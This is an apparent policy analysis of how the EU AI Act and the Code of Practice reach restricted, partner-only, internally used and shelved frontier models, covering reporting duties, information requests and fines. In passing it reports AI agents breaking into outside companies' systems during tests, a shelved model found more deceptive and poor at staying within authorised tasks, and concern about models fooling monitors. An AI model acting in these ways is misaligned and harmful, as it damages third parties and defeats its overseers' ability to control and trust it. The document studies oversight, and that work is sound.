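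Farrell read EU law more broadly, arguing that the AI Office had legal ways to act even before a model like Mythos officially reached the EU market, so long as the developer planned to deploy it there. He relied on Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as arising along a model's entire lifecycle. On this reading, the Act applies from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Commission has since taken a similar position. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

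The Act's timing rules lend this some support. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can happen before training is finished. That requirement would be odd if the Act applied only after a model was sold. But Recital 97 states that providers' obligations "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The two could be reconciled by reading the lifecycle duties as retrospective, so that a provider selling a model in the EU must be able to show that it managed the risks during development. On that reading, the AI Office would have to wait until the sale to enforce those duties.

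Farrell's argument also depends on the developer's plans, which are easy to deny and hard to check. Anthropic had said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It could still have planned to add a few European partners without a general release, but an official would have had little other evidence of its plans.

If even one of the more than 40 partners that Anthropic didn't name was a European organisation, or if the named partners had staff in Europe using the model, then Anthropic had very probably placed Mythos Preview on the EU market, and the more complicated arguments were unnecessary. CEPA's commentary on Europe's exclusion assumed that Anthropic had left Europe out.

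There is much less doubt about Mythos 5.2, because it shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2. The Commission's guidelines treat anything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model. If Fable 5.2 is on sale in the EU, Anthropic can hardly argue that limiting the version with fewer safeguards to vetted users keeps Mythos 5.2 off the market there. The argument over partner-only release therefore matters most for a model like Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart when it came out.

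### Use inside the developer's own offices

The AI Act does not explicitly cover models used only in-house, whereas California's law on frontier AI expressly covers risks from internal use. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the AI Act applies to such use and considers the question open. He gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before its public release. Anthropic's early in-house use of Mythos Preview was short by comparison.

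Pistillo finds four possible grounds for applying the Act, all in Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope. The most natural is "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A developer whose Paris office starts using its new coding assistant seems to fit that wording quite well. The other three grounds are that the system is placed on the market, that its user is established or located in the Union, and that its output is used there.

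All four begin with AI systems, but the systemic-risk duties apply to models. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) covers only placing them on the market, not "putting into service", and it is unclear whether a company that lets its own engineers use a model has supplied it to anyone.

The Commission's view of essential internal processes matters here because the Commission treats some internal use as a form of placing on the market. It bases this on Recital 97, not on the definition of supply. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which supports the Commission's view. Supporters of wide coverage can read "always" as overriding the exemption for internal processes, while opponents can answer that the obligations are only "relevant" once a model is on the market. Both readings are plausible, but a recital is a weak basis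 for a duty that the articles don't clearly impose.

Article 2(6) raises a different difficulty by exempting models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". One of the main ways AI companies use their best internal models is to build the next ones. A developer would call this scientific research, but its purpose is a commercial product. The company's legal and personnel departments may also use the same model, in which case research isn't its sole purpose.

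Pistillo would draw the line at the moment when internal use begins. The Act would not cover research, testing and development before that point, but it would cover internal deployment after it, unless the company had made the model and was using it for scientific research alone. This reading leaves no provision redundant, and it would have brought in Mythos Preview from February if Anthropic's use met one of the conditions in Article 2(1). However, it stretches the meaning of "market". Under the Commission's narrower test, an official would have to show that the internal use was essential to something the company sells. If engineers rely on an unreleased model to keep a chatbot running for European customers, that might be enough. If they merely find it convenient, it probably wouldn't be. The official would have to judge how much the product depends on the model, and the company holds all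 the evidence.

### Agents that escaped during testing

The drafters of the testing exemption don't seem to have considered that a model could break into outside companies' systems during a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In September, Google disclosed a similar case. Soares recounts that a Gemini model guessed its way into the systems of three real companies, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

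The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that happened during testing, before the companies placed the models on the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the Office had the power to investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that treating an escape as putting the agent into service would be "a bit of a stretch".

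A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, partly agreed: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out of its testing environment and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

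Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI agent incidents, points out that the Euronews report describes requests for information, not a finding that either company broke the law. Soares reports, however, that the Commission has acknowledged in another case that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. The Commission could regard that report as compulsory only if it thought the Act already applied.

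On the text alone, Scannell's argument is stronger. Article 2(8) explicitly names testing, and the European Commission itself tells companies in its general guidance that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act. The official's theory relies on an effect on the EU market, but the test in Articles 3(9) and 3(10) is whether somebody supplied the model there, and Hugging Face was a victim rather than a customer. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention a significant impact on the Union market, but it describes which dangers matter, not when a company's duties begin.

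The Commission could instead rely on the limit on real-world testing, since a test is no longer confined to a laboratory once an agent is inside another company's servers. But Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. That definition describes a planned trial and fits an accident poorly. Even if an accident did fit, the Commission would only have defeated the exemption. It would still need a ground in Article 2(1) for bringing the model within the Act.

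The AI Office has a stronger case if the model, or an earlier version of it, was already on sale in the EU. The exemption covers only activity before a provider places a model on the market, so a company can't use it for tests of a product it is already selling. If the model goes on sale later, the lifecycle duties would let the AI Office ask what happened during development, even on the cautious reading of those duties. Neither argument depends on treating a break-in as commercial activity. A model that its developer never sells in Europe, perhaps because it proved too dangerous, remains beyond the AI Office's reach.

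Specialists are divided too. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing and staff. However, he described those powers as restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, saw no clear consensus on models still in testing and attributed the difficulty to the Act being product legislation. He compared it with EU rules on liability for defective products, which let a manufacturer argue that it never meant the product to leave its hands. He asked whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it.

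That an agent caused the damage makes little difference to any of this. The European Commission regards agents as already covered, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. New guidelines or a court would have to settle some narrower points:

- whether the lifecycle duties bind a developer before it places a model on the market, or only let the AI Office look back afterwards;
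- whether harm in the EU can bring in a model that nobody has supplied there, and if so how much harm;
- whether "testing in real world conditions" includes a test that reaches the real world by accident;
- how far a company can change a model before it stops being the one already on sale.

The Commission has started collecting some of the facts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including where the incidents had affected the EU. The Commission can also revise its guidelines fairly quickly, and has promised to do so as technology and the market change. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, though in practice they bind the Commission, which bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it has to wait for a case. The most likely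 case is a developer challenging a fine for refusing to cooperate, which could take years. Until then, a company can answer the Commission's questions without conceding that it was required to.

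## What developers must send the European Commission without being asked

The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission of the model, keep technical documentation about it and report serious incidents. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't specify how to show that they have done so. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) fills in most of the detail, setting out which documents a signatory has to write, what goes in them and when the AI Office gets them. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Daniel Privitera, who commented on Mythos Preview in April 2026, were among the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted this part of the Code.

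Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They send their documents through EU SEND, the Commission's secure filing platform.

### Notification

The first document, a notification, can be due while the model is still in training. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the systemic-risk threshold or the provider knows that it will. Developers reserve computing power long before a large training run, so they can usually tell in advance that the model will meet the threshold.

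The notification can be short, because Article 52 requires only enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* describes it as detailed technical documentation, but the examples it gives are an estimate of the compute and the method of calculating it. A provider needn't describe what the model can do or who will use it unless it contests the classification, in which case it has to argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies.

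The AI Office learns from even a bare notification that a restricted model exists, which it might not otherwise find out. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it has to protect trade secrets and could probably leave out a model that its developer hasn't announced.

The notification is least reliable when a developer has declared no plans for Europe. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the final Code, says that, during development, the duty to notify covers models intended for the EU market. A developer that plans to serve only American partners can therefore argue that it has nothing to notify. The Commission can designate a model without a notification, but it must first learn of the model some other way.

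Notifications may also become so common that they give little warning. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code, the drafters wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years.

### Technical documentation

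Providers send their technical documentation only when an authority asks for it. Article 53, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires them to write it, keep it up to date and include the results of the model's evaluation. Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them as the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computing power and energy used. A national authority that needs the documentation for its supervisory work can ask the AI Office to request it.

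Signatories of the Code keep additional records for models with systemic risk. These include detailed descriptions of the evaluations they ran, their safeguards and how the model fits into larger systems. They hold these descriptions for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. They also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but don't have to gather that material in one place until the AI Office requests it. If a company has decided to hold a model back, its reasons should be somewhere in these records.

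The Act sets no deadline for finishing the documentation. In its early answers, the Commission included it among the duties that apply during development. This makes sense because a developer that took no notes during training would struggle to write them afterwards.

### The safety and security framework

A signatory's framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. It divides each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, into tiers based on measurable capabilities. For each tier, it describes the safeguards the company would need and names who is responsible for them.

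Two parts of the framework are especially useful to an authority concerned with restricted models. The first is the company's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far, which could give the AI Office some warning of another model like Mythos Preview. The second is an account of whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions to develop, release or use a model. Anthropic's account should be informative, because the company now reviews some applications for its restricted models with the US government.

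The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and do the same for every update. Once a model is on the market, the company must review the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The Code requires it to send the AI Office any resulting update, but not the review itself.

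Kwon and Casper identify this framework as the main document that the EU rules produce about models used only in-house. It is a poor substitute for a report on a particular model, because an official could learn from it what OpenAI would do with a model in its top cyber tier, but not whether OpenAI had such a model.

### The Model Report

The Model Report gives the AI Office its first detailed account of what a model can do. Signatories must provide the report by the time they place the model on the EU market, and may redact only what national security law requires. That exception could matter for restricted models, since in June the US government chose who could use Mythos 5. An American developer might be legally unable to show the AI Office the passages about the US government's role in a release.

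The report describes how the company trained the model, what it can do, how it tends to behave and how the company's own staff have used it, including to develop other models. It contains every test result relevant to systemic risk and explains how the company ran and scored each test. It must also explain how the company drew out the model's full abilities, since a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look safe. For each relevant test, the report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official could use this material to begin to work out why OpenAI and Irregular came to different views of GPT-6 Cyber, which is hard to do from their public summaries.

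The report must cover all the versions that the company sells or uses, and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.2 should therefore also describe Mythos 5.2, because the two share an underlying model. The Code reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed, but a model doesn't qualify if a known difference in its safeguards materially raises the risk. A version with its cyber safeguards lifted is therefore unlikely to qualify for the risk of cyberattacks.

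Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as similarly safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The Future of Life Institute's copy gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search, and a further 20 business days as enough time for most kinds of test. The Model Report includes the evaluators' own reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and describes the access they had. The evaluators can also send that description directly to the AI Office, which is a useful check on a developer that gave them very little access. The developer chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice.

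The company must also justify in detail its decision to go ahead, including why the risks are acceptable and how much margin for error it has left, and say what could foreseeably make that justification fail. It must describe how it reached the decision and whether anyone outside the company influenced it. An official asking why Anthropic released Fable 5 when it did would start with this part of the report.

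These reasons would cover some of the thinking behind a partner-only release. The Code's examples of safety measures include giving access only to vetted users and widening access gradually. A signatory must describe each safety measure, show that it is adequate and state its limitations. However, the Code doesn't expressly require developers to name their partners or explain why, for example, a bank got the model before a hospital, so a developer could complete every item without telling the AI Office who has access.

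The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the company must promptly send an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead and describes anything about the model that changes the wider risks, such as a new way of improving capabilities. The interim version doesn't have to include the test results.

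### Updates to the Model Report

A signatory must update the report if it has good reason to believe its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. Further training, new tools, a change in how customers use the model, or an accident involving a similar model could have that effect. If the signatory deliberately changes a model it sells, it must finish any required update to the report before putting the changed version on the market.

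The company needs to update the Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing else requires an update. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe. It must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with a log of what changed and why.

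It is less clear whether a provider must send an update when it gives a model to many more partners. The model stayed the same when Glasswing expanded in June. But the Code lists the release strategy and the number of business users among the things that can create systemic risk, and a material change in use is grounds for an update. An official could reasonably argue that a fourfold expansion qualifies, though Kwon and Casper point out that the provider decides what counts as material.

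### Serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The only deadline in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision, is "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories exact limits, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
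- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

The company must report once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even if it has no proof. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. A full analysis of the cause can come later. The company must report again at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

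Signatories have accepted these duties for the model's entire lifecycle. Under that wording, a signatory whose agents break into another company during a test has five days to report it, whether or not the Act itself requires it. The AI Office could therefore learn about a restricted model's accidents before it receives any information about the model's abilities. Signatories have to report near misses only as part of a pattern they think is connected to an actual incident.

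### A calendar for an invented model

Suppose a Californian company has signed the Code and is training its first model above the threshold. The run will take 4 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 100 days, so it reaches the threshold after 25 days. In June the company gives the model to ten partners outside the EU, and it has always meant to sell it in Europe later. The table shows the latest date each document could arrive, counting Monday to Friday as business days.

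| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Training starts, and the company knows the run will pass the threshold | The notification, by 25 January |
| 4 February | Training compute reaches 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| 22 February | Last day for the company to approve its framework | The framework, by 1 March |
| 1 June | Ten partners outside the EU get the model | Nothing |
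| 14 June | The company learns that the model has broken into another firm's network | A first incident report, by 19 June |
| 30 June | The company resolves the incident | A final incident report, by 29 August |
| 1 September | The first EU customers get the model | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 September | The 15 extra business days run out | The full Model Report, if the company delayed it |
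| 1 March 2028 | The model has been on the EU market for six months | An updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |

Between June and September, the partners use the model while the AI Office knows how much compute went into it and which general rules the company follows. The office receives more than this only because of the break-in. If the company uses all its extra time, the AI Office receives the test results 113 days after the first partner got the model.

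The tests may also come late. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market, but the Code doesn't set the same deadline for a release elsewhere. If the company allows 20 business days to find outside evaluators and another 20 for their work, it can start the search as late as 7 July, five weeks after its partners began using the model.

Small changes to the facts can change the dates considerably. If one partner's engineers in Dublin use the model from the first day, the company has probably placed it on the EU market, and the Model Report is due on 1 June. If the company has no plans for Europe until 1 August, it can argue that it didn't have to notify anyone before then. The notification would then be due by 15 August and the company would have to approve its framework by 18 August, so the AI Office would have about two weeks to prepare for a model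 that others had been using since June.

### A model that its developer decides not to release

These rules produce much less information when the developer never releases the model, even if an authority would very much want to see its test results, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

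Whether OpenAI had to notify the Commission of GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how it trained the model. If the model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, as its name suggests it might have, the Commission would count the two as one model and OpenAI would not have needed to send a new notification. If it came from a new run, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission well before the tests, since it planned to sell the model. In either case, the Commission would not have learned about deception from a notification.

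The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra would not by itself have required a Model Report, because that duty depends on placing the model on the market. Poor test results alone would not have required an incident report either. The results might have required OpenAI to update its report on GPT-6 Astra if they gave it reason to doubt that the earlier model was safe, but OpenAI would have made that judgment itself. The Model Report for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, should explain how OpenAI developed that model. But the Code calls for a comparison only with other models the company has put on the market, so OpenAI could leave out GPT-6.1 Astra.

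OpenAI might still have had to send a Model Report if it was already using GPT-6.1 Astra in-house for something essential to its products, because the Commission counts such use as placing the model on the market. Reuters' account doesn't establish that it was. The Commission's earlier answers were stricter and said that no model with systemic risk qualified for the exemption for internal processes. By comparison, California and New York require regular summaries of risks from internal use.

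Under the rules, the Commission would probably have received at most a notification, with no explanation of why OpenAI held the model back. OpenAI's records of its key decisions should contain that explanation. The AI Office can request those records, and in this case it knew from press reports what to ask for. But the ten-year period for keeping detailed test records starts only when a model goes on the market, so it never starts for an abandoned model.

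The Code tells companies not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. One reason to leave things this way is that a company that had to write a long report on every failed candidate might test less thoroughly or record less. But a one-page notice that a company had shelved a model, with the main reason, would take little work. The company may use the same training methods in its next model, and the AI Office would know what to look for in that model's Model Report.

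### Developers that have not signed the Code

PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign the Code, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has the same reporting commitments on systemic risk as OpenAI, but must show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must still notify the Commission, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents, because the Act itself imposes those duties. For its other duties, Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. It could also follow a European harmonised standard once one exists. Unlike signing the Code, this would create a legal presumption that the company complies with the duties the standard covers.

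In practice, a company that has not signed the Code has to tell the AI Office what it is doing to comply and argue that this is enough. The European Commission lists reports on how non-signatories intend to comply among the documents that providers should submit through EU SEND. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says these companies may receive more requests for information than signatories do. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, another firm's summary, says they may also face more requests for access to their models. The Commission can take commitments under the Code into account in a company's favour when it sets a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

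Article 55 sets no deadline for a non-signatory's account and doesn't require anything like the Model Report's random samples and outside evaluations. A non-signatory could give a new model to a few European partners and argue that its existing account already covered the model. The AI Office might then have to ask for the test results that a signatory would have sent on the day of release.

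## Requesting more information and checking the answers

The AI Office may have to ask the developer who has access to a restricted model, and it normally starts informally. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and says the office may use its formal powers when those talks are not enough.

The office held informal dialogues with companies for a year before it could compel anyone to answer. An engineer can explain a test on a call in less time than a legal department needs to approve a written reply, and may speak more freely when the wording can't lead to a fine. But a company can decline an informal question, or answer only the easy part, without penalty.

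### How a formal request works

A request for information is a formal Commission demand for documents or answers. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official online text of the provision, sets out the procedure:

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The office can skip this step, for example if it wants the company's records before anyone has had time to tidy them.
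2. The Commission sends the request. It must state the legal basis and the purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
3. The provider or its representative must supply the information. A lawyer can reply for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for the contents.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require, such as evaluation results, and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". That could include access logs, minutes of meetings or a written answer to a new question, but only if the Commission needs them to assess compliance. It can ask how well a safety measure works because providers have a duty to reduce risk. It probably couldn't ask for a list of unpatched flaws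 in French hospital software, even if a cyber agency wanted one.

The case for requesting a list of partners is less obvious. If a developer relies on vetting its users to keep a dangerous model safe, the Commission can hardly judge that safeguard without knowing whom the company accepted, whom it refused and why. The Commission would find it harder to justify asking why a bank got the model before a hospital, since the developer could call that a business decision. An official might do better to ask for the selection criteria and the dates of access, then check whether the criteria explain the order.

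The wording of a request affects how much the Commission can do with the reply. If an official asks a developer to describe how it selects partners, a page of general principles would be a complete answer, and the Commission could not fine the developer for leaving out details. The official could instead ask for a list of every organisation that had access on 1 June, the date each one got it, the applications the company had refused by then and the record of the meeting that approved the list. If the Commission later found that an organisation missing from the list had access on 1 June, the answer would be incomplete.

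Article 91 applies only to the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to question a partner. The article sets no minimum or maximum deadline, so an official can ask for incident logs within days and allow several weeks for an explanation of how a company scored its tests.

### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel helps the AI Office decide what to ask. Its 60 independent experts, most of them academics, serve renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission, their main tasks include alerting the office to systemic risks and advising it on how to classify and evaluate models. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped draft the Code of Practice. All the experts have signed confidentiality declarations, which a developer would expect before they saw its documents.

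The panel can send the Commission a "duly substantiated" request to seek information from a provider. The Commission may do so if the panel needs the information for its tasks and the demand is proportionate, but it can also refuse. This process could be useful for an unfamiliar restricted model. The panel's tasks include working out how to evaluate a model, so it may have good grounds to ask for test methods before anyone suspects the company of breaking a rule.

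The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or should count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission may then use its investigative powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its full powers began.

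That plan had a serious weakness, because the European Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), when only two months of the gap remained. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, there was apparently no panel to send an alert about it.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that helps build better AI. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The panel may have suggested the question, but neither the panel nor the Commission has said so publicly.

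### What a bad answer can cost

Misleading the Commission can cost a company as much as breaking the substantive rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that Article 101, which sets this ceiling, also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. As a formula:

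maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × worldwide annual turnover

The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A large developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a small developer with a turnover of €30 million, 3% would be only €900,000, so the maximum is €15 million, half its annual turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that high for a careless answer, but a small provider still risks a larger fine relative to its turnover.

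How much the fine deters the large developer depends on how likely it thinks the Commission is to catch it. If it puts the chance at one in ten, even the largest possible fine has an expected cost of €120 million, roughly one day's turnover. The fine is a much better deterrent if the AI Office can check what companies tell it.

A company that doesn't answer faces slightly different consequences from one that answers falsely. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that companies are legally required to answer, but that the Commission sends a second request before fining a company for failing to reply. EU competition law makes a similar distinction between a simple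 request and one that the Commission issues as a formal decision. A company might therefore gain a few weeks by not answering, though it would draw attention to itself.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week. On 1 September the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies, as The Star reports in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests could lead to a formal investigation. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

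Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Agence Europe that there were two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The number of companies that received each is less clear. Euractiv applies the figure of more than 30 only to copyright, while Borak applies it to safety and transparency together. The difference may arise because, according to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. If all of the 30 or so companies received the other questions, only some of them would have had to answer the safety questions, but the Commission has not published how many.

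The copyright strand went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen described the safety questions to Euractiv in more detail. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models, both online and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
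- how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

These questions are sensible for any frontier model, and the one about outside evaluators is especially useful for a restricted model because few other outsiders can test it. But none of the public accounts mentions a question about who receives a restricted model or why. The question about monitoring, at least as Virkkunen described it, concerns models that the public can use, so a developer could answer it fully without explaining how it monitors fifty partners who have a version with fewer safeguards.

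### When OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs

News reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients. Forkast, a news site, names both, along with Google. However, it dates the requests to 29 August, three days after Euractiv and Borak reported them, so it isn't reliable on the details.

The better evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests later. Euronext reported that at the end of July, after both companies had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins, an official said the Commission had yet to see whether it needed to follow up more formally. In August Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. Agence Europe, as summarised by Cornelißen, also reported that the requests had mostly gone to companies outside the informal talks. OpenAI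 and Anthropic were part of those talks, and on 11 September the Commission still described its contact with both as close.

By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published that day. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that Virkkunen said so in an interview and that several Chinese companies had also received binding demands. Constantin relates a later Euronews report that the Commission made the demands of OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Office had judged the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that dates the requests to October.

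If Bloomberg is right about the month, the requests went out between 1 and 9 October. Some doubt remains because the Commission never named the August recipients, and Virkkunen gave no date in her interview. Inside IT also mentions the August requests straight after her remarks, so a reader could take the two companies to be among the 30 or so August recipients.

The date matters because Article 91 ties the penalty for a misleading answer to a formal request. If OpenAI and Anthropic received no formal request before October, they probably faced no such penalty for leaving something important out of the documents they volunteered during the summer. The Commission could still have pursued a company for breaching other duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

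In early December the Commission was assessing both companies' replies. According to Stanciuc, it was also preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing.

### Checking an answer against other evidence

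When a developer replies, an official first needs to see what is missing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful checklist of questions about the models that AI companies use for important in-house work, such as writing training code or testing other models. The four researchers, from MATS Research in Berkeley, deliberately include models that are also available outside the company, so their definition would cover a model that staff use for such work and partners use to find software flaws.

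The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table gives examples from each category and ways an official could check the answers.

| Category | Questions that Charnock and colleagues suggest | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model relate to the company's public ones? How does it score on a few public benchmarks? | Run the same benchmarks on the related public model and ask the company to explain the gap |
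| Usage | What tasks does the model do? Does it work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Ask for a random sample of activity logs |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors? | Ask outside evaluators what they tried and how often they succeeded |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? | Compare the written rules with access records and staff accounts |

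Some of the best questions have numerical answers, such as what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews. If a company replies that experts review 80% of changes, an official can disprove that with a log showing 30%. Almost nothing an official learns later can disprove a vague reply, such as that people supervise the model closely. Charnock and colleagues make the related argument that disclosures create a record outsiders can use to check a company's later claims and practices.

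For a partner-only release, the question about employees' access should also cover the partners' staff, the cloud companies that host the model and anyone who got access before the public announcement. An official would also want to know which safeguards the company switched off for each group of partners, and what would make the company withdraw access.

Developers have reasons to resist giving such detail. Charnock and colleagues accept that it could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, or help an attacker or a misaligned model get around the company's safeguards. They would publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence, which seems reasonable if the regulator can prevent leaks. They argue less convincingly that exposing worrying uses is ultimately in a developer's interest, because the company can then fix them before something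 goes wrong. That may be true over several years, but a company about to launch a product may care more about the next few weeks.

The AI Office can check some answers without new evidence. It can compare a company's reply with that company's Model Report, earlier incident reports and public system cards. It can also compare replies across companies, because many of them have answered similar questions. If most developers say their evaluators had several weeks with a model and one gives them three days, the AI Office can ask that developer about the difference.

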